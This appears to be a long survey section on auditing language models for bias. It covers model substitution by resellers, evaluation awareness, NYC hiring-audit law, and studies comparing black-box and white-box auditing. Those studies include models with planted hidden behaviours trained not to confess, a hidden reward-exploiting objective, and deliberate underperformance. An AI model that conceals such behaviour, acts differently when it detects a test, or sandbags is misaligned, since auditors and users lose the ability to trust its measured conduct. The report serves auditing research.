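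Resellers can also make detection harder by substituting another model for only some requests. With two rounds of questions, the method detected a budget substitute 95% of the time once the substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. Substitutes in the same class as the genuine model had to handle 22% to 55% of requests to be detected as often. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers another tactic, in which a provider recognises benchmark questions and sends only those to the genuine model.

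*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed check suggests, but does not prove, that a reseller substituted another model. A bias audit run through one of these services might attribute bias, or its absence, to the wrong model.

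### What repeated testing adds

Even an official endpoint can change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested one OpenAI endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly asked models to score a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it about 75 through the API and 72 on the website. Three months later the API score was still 75, but 13 of 15 runs on the website gave 0, a change that monitoring only the API would have missed.

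Repeating an audit shows whether its result still holds and narrows down when a change occurred. Running a full bias audit every day would be expensive. It is cheaper to run a small test for changes often and repeat the full audit when that test detects one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, which requests a single token and compares its probabilities over time. The test can detect one step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it needs grey-box access.

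Frequent tests also need a stricter threshold, since a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. The Bonferroni correction would prevent nearly all of them, but the test would then miss more small changes.

A change alarm doesn't show that a model has become less fair or less accurate. The absence of an alarm is also weaker evidence of an unchanged model than it seems, since a provider might use another model only at busy times or for certain customers. Testers can reduce the risk of missing this by testing at different times and from different accounts.

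### Models that recognise a test

Recent models often generate text saying that they may be under evaluation. A model that behaves differently in those cases may look fairer in an audit than it is in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the activations of all six models studied distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary ones to some extent, so a model may detect a test even when its output doesn't mention one.

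There is little direct evidence on whether this changes measured bias. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, and most models' estimates leaned towards the good cause. When the researchers added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias shrank in almost every model they retested and nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7. This shows that a bias can shrink when a model has reason to think someone is measuring it, although the study measured bias towards good causes rather than towards a demographic group, and being told about a test is different from noticing one.

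*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) studied gender bias in six open models. Prompts that looked more like a bias test made the models more likely to choose "they" and less likely to choose "he". However, some of these prompts explicitly asked for a gendered pronoun, so the models may have been answering a different question without recognising a test.

Evidence from disguised audits is mixed. According to Vohra and Ravikiran, *FairFund-Bench* (2026) found disparities in charitable aid decisions that were several times larger when the comparison was disguised. They used a similar disguise in hiring, giving the four candidates applications of different quality. When asked directly what the request was for, the models called it a fairness test only 2% of the time, compared with 89% without the disguise. Even so, the average ranks of Black and White applicants differed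 by only 0.01 of a place, and the result excluded a penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05. If recognizing the test had suppressed a large bias in these hiring decisions, the disguise should have revealed it. The results for lending and medical triage were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of the size reported for aid.

The undisguised comparisons always ended in ties, but they could not show whether recognising a test affected the models' answers. The models also ranked candidates equal when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and called those comparisons fairness tests just as often, so the ties may simply have occurred because the applications were otherwise identical. A tester could learn more by submitting paired applications one at a time, with and without a note about an evaluation, and checking whether the note changes the gap between groups.

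## Case studies of bias tests used to show compliance

Employers and lenders also use bias tests to show that they comply with the law. A test can show this only if it measures what the law prohibits, and US law prohibits two different kinds of discrimination.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) describes disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means deciding by a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, as when a bank's model refuses a woman a loan because she is a woman. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that has unequal results for different groups and that the employer or lender can't justify. It may arise if the model refuses everyone with less than two years in their current job and more women than men are in that position.

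Paired tests are relevant to disparate treatment because they show whether decisions change with a name or another sign of a protected characteristic. But disparate treatment is partly about intent, and Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box audits can't show what developers intended.

Selection rates among real applicants can reveal disparate impact from the two-year rule, which a paired test would not detect. But a gap in those rates doesn't settle a disparate impact case, because the bank could defend the rule by showing that it predicts repayment. Even then, according to Zollo and colleagues, the bank would have to drop the rule if a less discriminatory alternative met the same business need. Neither test can show whether such an alternative exists. To find out, someone has to try other rules or models on the same applicants and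 compare both the gaps in selection rates and the quality of the predictions. An outsider could send the same letters to several companies' models, but would need the bank's repayment records to know whether the model with the smallest gap predicted repayment well enough.

The federal government has recently turned against disparate impact claims. In an opinion of 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applies the doctrine unconstitutionally under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) lists the limits the opinion would place on such claims. One is that the person suing must identify an equally effective alternative, so a measured gap would count for less on its own.

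The DOJ opinion is a legal memo, not a court ruling. It leaves Title VII unchanged and doesn't end private or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memo may complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for disparate impact.

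### Equal summaries, unequal interviews

Zollo and colleagues ran four experiments to show how a developer could follow common testing practice and still deploy a discriminatory model. All the models they tested had public weights, and the language models were small.

One experiment tested five models on summarising résumés for a hiring manager. The researchers had GPT-4o write 250 résumés for social workers, then made four copies of each with names typical of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Each model summarised all 1,000 résumés. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording a new summary reproduces. For every model, the four groups' average scores were within 0.02 of each other. Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so a developer who wanted good summaries of equal quality across the groups might have chosen it.

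A larger model, Llama-3-70B, then played the hiring manager. It rated each candidate from 1 to 10 based on the summary, and candidates rated 9 or higher received interviews. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, White candidates received interviews about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic candidates with the same résumés. The largest gap with Gemma-2-2B's summaries was under 2 points.

To test whether the names themselves influenced the simulated manager, the researchers had Llama-2-7B summarise the résumés without names, then added the names. The largest gap fell from 5.2 points to 2, so most of the original gap seems to have come from the summaries.

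Two summaries by another model, Qwen2-7B, illustrate the problem with ROUGE. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" scored 0.42 and the one for "John Harris" scored 0.33, but John's was over a third longer and described him as compassionate, and only John got an interview. Across the five models, differences in the summaries' tone, length and keywords tracked the interview gaps better than ROUGE did. Five models are too few to show that these measures would work elsewhere.

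The 5.2-point gap is also a difference of only 13 résumés out of 250. By McNemar's test, that would be significant only if the two versions received different decisions in at most 43 pairs, and Zollo and colleagues don't report how many did. The simulated manager ran at a temperature of 1.0, so some decisions probably differed by chance. The experiment supports the point that equal scores for text need not lead to equal selection, but it is weak evidence that Llama-2-7B in particular discriminates. The researchers present it as an illustration, not a realistic simulation of hiring.

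### Results that depend on the test

Another experiment used red teaming, in which testers attack a model with prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Seven language models each wrote 1,000 hostile questions about women, such as whether women have souls. The researchers asked four chatbots these questions and counted an attack as successful if a classifier rated the answer as toxic, meaning abusive or hateful.

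Llama-3-8B looked the most biased of the four chatbots on all seven sets of questions taken together, but the least biased on the set that Mistral-7B wrote. A developer who happened to use only Mistral-7B's questions could have reported Llama-3-8B as the fairest choice. Using several sets makes this less likely. It also makes it harder to pick a favourable set on purpose, which would be easy when the rules don't specify the method.

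The researchers then tested whether results from single questions held up in conversation. They placed hostile questions about gay people after zero, one, three or five exchanges about school mathematics or health. Gemma-2-9B gave fewer toxic answers than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when the hostile question came first, but consistently gave more when it followed other exchanges. A bank's customers might likewise ask several ordinary questions before one that draws a bad answer, and a test of isolated questions would miss this.

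Both experiments are better evidence about the tests than about the models. The prompts told the chatbots that they could be negative, which few customers would do. The researchers also tuned each chatbot's settings by hand. Llama-3-8B had the highest temperature of the four chatbots, and Gemma-2-9B had a higher one than Gemma-2-2B, so the settings may explain some of the differences between models. The settings don't explain why the rankings reversed, since each chatbot kept the same ones throughout. The conversations were also scripted, and Gemma-2-9B wrote the earlier answers for both models.

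In the last experiment, the researchers deliberately varied the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator. This setting controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. They asked for photos of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic women, with 128 images of each group, and used a classifier to score how sexualised the images were. At a guidance scale of 3, the four groups had similar scores. From 7 upwards, the scores for Hispanic women were far higher than the others, which stayed low. An audit at the lowest setting would have missed this difference. However, the classifier itself could respond differently to different groups, and the researchers don't report checking its scores against people's judgements.

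No one seems to have published a repeat of these four experiments on newer models, but some later work on commercial models has found similar results. Karvonen and Marks, for example, found that gaps in hiring decisions appeared when they added ordinary details to a prompt. Newer models could plausibly also pass a simple test and fail a realistic one, but the 2024 rankings are of little use to anyone choosing a model now.

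### New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is one of the first laws to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an automated tool to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023.

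The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls these "disparate impact" audits because they measure only that form of bias, not disparate treatment, and only by race and gender.

An employer can have such an audit done for a closed model because the calculation needs only the decisions and the applicants' demographic categories. An outsider with black-box access doesn't have either set of data.

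The law covers only tools that produce a simplified output, such as a score, a category or a recommendation. It also applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law might well not cover a model that writes résumé summaries, as in the experiment by Zollo and colleagues.

### An impact ratio by hand

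The city's rules include an example in which a tool selected 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. White applicants had the highest selection rate of any racial group, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is

$$\frac{170/390}{412/797} = \frac{0.436}{0.517} \approx 0.84.$$

Auditors often compare such figures with the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.84 meets the rule, but the 8-point gap between the two selection rates is statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.74 to 0.96.

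Whether the tool passes therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption in a statistical test to a legal presumption. On the same data, the tool would pass if the law presumed that the ratio was at least 0.8 until someone showed otherwise, but fail if the employer had to show that the ratio was above 0.8.

Local Law 144 sets no threshold for audit results. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no specific action, whatever the audit finds. An employer can therefore publish an audit that shows a large disparity and comply fully with Local Law 144, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

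Small groups make the ratios unstable. In the same example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable figures, but the audit may then provide little information about those groups.

Missing demographic data can matter even more. The example leaves out 250 applicants whose sex or race the employer didn't know. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio for Black applicants would fall below 0.8. The department doesn't allow auditors to infer the missing demographics, for instance from names.

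For tools that give scores, the audit replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity at the employer's pass mark. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

### What reviews of the audits found

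Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the law's definition, so an outsider can't tell whether the other 98% were breaking the law or using tools it doesn't cover. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

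In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. An audit with many small groups can easily produce one low ratio by chance, so the 53% figure isn't a rate of discrimination. Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require.

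Missing data affected 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the applicants with unknown demographics belonged to the group in question. If $s$ of the $a$ known applicants in a group were selected and $x$ applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}.$$

For Black applicants in the city's example, $s = 170$, $a = 390$ and $x = 250$, so the rate could be anywhere from 27% to 66%. With the White rate unchanged, the impact ratio could range from 0.51 to 1.27. On this calculation, which the researchers acknowledge is a worst case, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones.

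The data often came from other employers. The rules allow an auditor to pool records from several companies that use the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs. Suppose one employer selects 40% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.5. If its applicants make up a tenth of a pool in which every other employer selects 40% of both, the pooled ratio is $0.38/0.40 = 0.95$. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

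If there isn't enough historical data, an auditor may use test data, and 16% of the reports did. The department has set no requirements for such data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, which gives every group about the same result however the tool behaves. Matched résumés would be more sensible, but they would remove the differences between real applicants that a disparate impact study is meant to include.

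Some companies made strong claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of any bias. The published version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

Official checks were also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city department that enforces the law had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. In addition, 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department.

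Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more audits with fewer errors, but it wouldn't make a median score or a pooled ratio more informative about a particular employer.

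### What official rules accept

The Australian government's rules are the most favourable to black-box testing. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27*, part of a technical standard for government agencies, requires agencies to test how systems perform against metrics chosen in advance, including tests for fairness and bias. For off-the-shelf systems, agencies are asked to consider standard benchmarks and comparisons with competing systems, both possible with a closed model. People must also check that the tests are correct, consistent and complete. The statement doesn't specify a benchmark or a pass mark, so an agency still has to justify its choice.

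The same statement calls for testing whether the system logs relevant changes, along with the version and the person responsible. An agency may be unable to confirm this for a closed model.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of systems for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, must assess their own compliance or have an approved body do so. They must also address bias in the training data, which outsiders can't check without outside-the-box access. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. The Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The testing must use state-of-the-art methods, but the Act doesn't prescribe one, and the red-teaming experiment shows that the choice of method can matter a great deal.

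US federal guidance has changed the most. Zollo and colleagues judged testing methods against President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a 2024 Office of Management and Budget memo that called for tests under conditions close to real use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the budget office replaced its earlier AI memos that April.

In December 2025, the budget office issued guidance on "unbiased AI" that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Vendors can support their case largely with documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, which is a developer's summary of a model's training and testing. The executive order behind the guidance directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. "Bias" here mainly means political slant, so a paired test on names or an impact ratio could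 not show that a vendor complies.

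## Experiments that compare black-box and white-box access

US agencies that follow this guidance will often have to judge a model without access to its weights. Researchers disagree about how much this limits an auditor. Two papers from 2024 set out the main arguments, and later experiments compared what auditors found with different kinds of access to the same models.

### The case against black-box audits

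Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their conclusions depend on those guesses. Black-box tests are therefore poor at finding rare failures, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. If the bank's model refused every applicant who mentioned one particular employer, an auditor who never wrote that employer's name would miss the problem.

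A black-box auditor can't examine the parts of a system separately. Developers usually respond to failures found in black-box tests by training the model on the failing examples, which can leave the cause in place. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model on them to pass the audit.

The third complaint is that explanations are often unreliable. Language models asked to justify a decision tend not to describe what drove it, and many methods that infer reasons by altering the input are also misleading. This complaint applies less to a simple paired test of names.

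With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to find which changes to an input would push a model towards a failure, instead of searching blindly. The auditor can also alter the activations directly, which sometimes exposes a failure that is hard to trigger with text. Fine-tuning on a few examples can bring out abilities that earlier training had suppressed. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box audits find more problems even in a system that customers will only use as a black box. They reject as unsubstantiated Google's 2021 claim, made while lobbying on the EU AI Act, that there would always be better ways, such as input-output audits, to verify a system's performance than access to its source code.

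### The case for starting with behaviour

Cen and Alur ask what an auditor could learn from the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the finished model. Models that share any one of the first three can still differ in accuracy and fairness, because the result also depends on many other choices developers make. An auditor can learn how a particular system behaves only from the finished model. If the bank's model regularly approves men and refuses women with identical letters, that finding holds regardless of the training data.

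Black-box tests expose few trade secrets, and an auditor can run them before a system goes into use. The same test works on differently built models, so auditors can reuse it after a change of architecture and compare models from different companies. Machines are also easier to audit this way than people, since a hiring manager who knows about an audit can misreport whom they would hire. However, an app can behave differently from its API and a model can detect a test, so the results of black-box audits are not guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice, contrary to Cen and Alur's claim.

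They don't consider black-box access sufficient for everything. It doesn't show whether developers followed good practice, and it reveals little about how to correct a fault. They suggest writing the audit as a statistical test to see what other information the auditor needs. For New York's impact ratios, the auditor also needs to know the mix of real applicants, which the model's weights would not show. An audit of whether a model has "unlearned" someone's personal data might need more than queries.

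Casper and colleagues agree with Cen and Alur that auditors should have at least black-box access and that some audits need more. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box and outside-the-box access whenever a system calls for close scrutiny. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, because a procedure that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to the internals of each. How much access auditors need then depends largely on whether those who can see inside a model find things that others miss.

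### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the *AuditBench* benchmark by planting one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, inventing citations when users asked for sources on AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic.

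Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for half of the models and a stronger one for the rest.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

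| Tool added to chat | Access | Successful runs, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5 |
| Raw text completion, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2 |
| Prefilled replies, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6 |
| Records of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3 |

The first of the three tools is raw text completion, in which the tester sends plain text without the usual chat format and the model continues it. The second makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The third is prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's reply. A helper, which was another language model, wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the same three tools did no better than chat alone, at 34.5% to 35.0%.

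All three tools count as black-box, but they require more control over the input than an ordinary conversation allows. Many closed services accept only chat messages and don't let customers write the first words of the model's reply. An outsider testing such a service therefore works under conditions closer to those behind the 35.5% result than those behind the 58% result.

The five white-box tools gave mixed results. They included sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label, and activation oracles, models trained to describe activations in words. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success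 rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

An extra tool can do harm by distracting the agent. Steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations, in this case to push it towards honesty. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. In other runs, a tool produced good evidence that the agent didn't use. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about the formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

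One document-trained model had a planted scepticism about specific laws on AI. Chat alone exposed it in 1 run out of 16, a sparse autoencoder in 8 and an activation oracle in 14. Prefilling and text completion, each used with the helper, each exposed it in 15. None of the white-box tools helped to expose the favouritism towards Anthropic staff. On the models with the weaker training, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 when it could have the model write users' messages. The invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated staff of different companies. That comparison gave the decisive evidence. It was in effect a paired test, and any customer who thought to vary the user's employer could have run it.

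### How far the planted models resemble real ones

Text completion did best largely because half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents. It succeeded in about 85% of runs on those models, which implies about 31% on the others. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour will readily continue such a description. A commercial model that absorbed a bias from ordinary text or human ratings was probably not trained on comparable documents. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

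The success rates also measure only detection. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't show how often an agent would report one in a model that had none. One correct guess out of ten isn't a finding either, because the auditor would still have to work out which guess was right. A more capable agent might also make better use of the white-box evidence. The results are a good reason to doubt that access to weights helps by itself, but they don't show that black-box tools are better in general.

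In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), white-box tools did better than reading a model's inputs and outputs alone. They were less successful with direct questions, because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret internally, which leaves little to find in the activations. A bank's auditor looking for bias would similarly have to examine the activations while the model was making a decision that the bias affected.

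### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the automated scoring used in its training. They asked four human teams, who didn't know the aim, to investigate the model. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only query the model through an API, did not.

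This result supports Casper and colleagues most directly, but it rests on four teams, which may have differed in skill. The successful teams also had access to both the weights and the training data. Some of them searched the data for suspicious material, so part of their success came from outside-the-box access and might not have needed the weights.

In another game, auditors looked for models that deliberately performed below their ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify them. Auditors therefore can't tell from a low accuracy score alone whether a model lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

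### Planted biases in medical models

*AuditBench* included no biases about race, sex or age. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three such biases in copies of Llama 3.1 8B that answered medical questions. One made the model more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, another made it choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third made it choose low doses for Asian patients.

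An auditing agent saw ten of a model's biased answers. It could then question the model and, in some conditions, use one of three white-box tools. A judge scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5. Across 163 models, the agent described the racial bias best and the age bias worst. All three white-box tools helped it describe the racial bias, but steering the model towards honesty lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21.

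The agent's success without white-box tools correlated strongly (0.79) with whether the model's written reasoning revealed the bias. This suggests that black-box access works well when the reasoning includes the bias, such as choosing a low dose because the patient was Asian, and much less well when the reasoning omits it. Paired tests can still detect an omitted bias, as those by Karvonen and Marks did in hiring, but only if the auditor already suspects that the attribute matters.

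The agent had an easier task than a real auditor, who would not start with ten examples of the bias. The method of planting a bias can also affect what the tools find. Wang and her co-authors examined an older set of models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" about whether to buy a car. One of them gave no reasons when asked to explain itself, which made it harder to audit, but this difficulty was unrelated to its hidden rule.

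### Neutralising race and gender inside a model

The other half of Karvonen and Marks' study is the clearest use of white-box access to address bias. After finding gaps in interview rates, the researchers tried to remove them in four open models by editing the models' activations.

The activations at one layer of a model are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Karvonen and Marks ran the model on short invented scenarios in which people had either typically White or typically Black names, and averaged the activations for each group. The line from one average to the other gives a "race direction", which they rescaled so that numbers that vary a lot didn't dominate. They found a gender direction in the same way.

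Let $u$ be the race direction, scaled to length 1, and let $v$ be the activations at some point while the model reads an application. The product $v \cdot u$ measures how far along the race direction $v$ lies. If $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages on this measure, the edit for race is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

Suppose the average along the race direction is 3 for White names and 1 for Black names, so $b = 2$. Two applications that measure 2.8 and 1.1 both move to 2, while everything at right angles to the race direction stays the same. The model can no longer tell the two applications apart along that direction. Karvonen and Marks made this change for race and gender at every layer and every token.

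On real résumés, the edit reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1, even though the directions came from invented scenarios. It removed most of the 11-point gap in Mistral Small 24B.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A cruder version, which set the measure to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points.

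The researchers could not try this edit on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because they had no access to the weights. They could show gaps in those models but not whether the edit would remove them. They measured the edit's success with paired tests, so the white-box method still depended on a black-box one. An auditor who accepted the edit as a remedy without testing the model's decisions afterwards would be assuming that it worked.

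### Race or prestige

Behaviour alone had not shown whether the models' preference for the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over Georgetown and Emory reflected race or prestige. The same edit helped clarify this. The résumés in that test omitted names and instead had an added line saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network.

The researchers had tried to make the comparison fair by choosing colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities, Washington and Atlanta. But a college name can still suggest things other than race, such as academic focus. Further black-box tests, such as comparisons of more pairs of colleges, could have narrowed this down but not settled it, because no two colleges differ only in the race of their students.

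The race direction used in the edit came from separate scenarios that signalled race by means other than colleges. Neutralising it shrank the gap to a low level, as it had for names. If the models had preferred Howard for its prestige alone, most of the preference should have remained. The result is fairly strong evidence that the models inferred race from the college and that this inference affected their decisions.

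Karvonen and Marks say they can't definitively isolate race as the cause. Names can also indicate social class, so the direction may include more than race. Editing every layer could also disturb other information the decision depended on. One check would be to edit an unrelated direction by the same amount and see whether the preference for Howard survives.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

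Testers can detect a gap of several percentage points with a few thousand tests, whether or not they have the model's weights. That is too few tests to detect an invented promise that appears in one letter out of a million. Ruling out that rate would take about three million tests without a failure. Several groups have tried to estimate such rates with far fewer tests.

Most of their methods use importance sampling, in which the tester deliberately chooses inputs that are likely to fail and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be how often input $x$ occurs in real use, $q(x)$ how often the tester chooses it, and $F(x)$ equal to 1 if it fails and 0 if not. The failure rate in real use is the average of

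$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}F(x)$$

over the tester's inputs. Suppose the bank's model fails on 1 letter in 100,000, always on letters of a certain kind. A tester who makes such letters 1,000 times as common will see about 10 failures in 1,000 tests. Each one counts as only 1/1,000 of a failure, which gives the right estimate of 1 in 100,000.

The formula can be used with only black-box access. The auditor in the earlier example found that the model mishandled 40% of letters from applicants with income from three countries. If the bank knows that such letters make up 0.5% of the letters it receives, it can calculate that they add 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate. An outsider usually doesn't know that share, and nobody can oversample a kind of letter they haven't thought of. White-box methods try to find the dangerous inputs automatically.

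Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods for estimating how often random text would make a particular token the model's most likely next token. They used tiny language models with one, two or four layers, and chose tokens whose true rates, measured from about 4.3 billion samples, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have produced no instances of the chosen token.

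Two of the methods used gradients to find inputs that produced the token, then applied importance sampling. The third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), split each recorded activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counted how many of these would produce the token. The gradient methods gave the best estimates, and all three methods did better than plain sampling.

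That ranking depends on how the estimates are scored. The gradient methods sometimes found no triggering input and returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a real auditor wouldn't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the methods on the same tokens without this adjustment and added a new method that searches among activations in stages. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method came first on two of the three models and tied with QLD on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD did better than the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. Auditors might prefer overestimates if they are worried about catastrophic failures, but might not if they have to investigate every warning.

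The experiments above all concern single tokens from models far smaller than any commercial one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) came closer to practical use in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt when its output is sampled at random. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

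One way to reduce the number of answers needed is to steer a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, collect answers from the copy, and weight each by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, on 20 leading questions for each. It needs the model's weights, both to steer the copy and to calculate the probabilities.

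The researchers also had another model reword each request in 25 ordinary ways, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful rewording. White-box access was useful for estimating the first figure, but testers without it could discover the second by asking the reworded question a few times.

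### What partial access adds

Even grey-box access would save a tester a lot of work. Suppose the model approves a letter with probability 0.60. Estimating that to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,300 submissions if the tester sees only the decisions. If the service returns token probabilities and the model answers in a single word, one submission is enough. The saving is smaller for a model that reasons first, because the probability of "approve" then depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run. Casper and colleagues add that token probabilities can guide a search for failures, though less efficiently than gradients.

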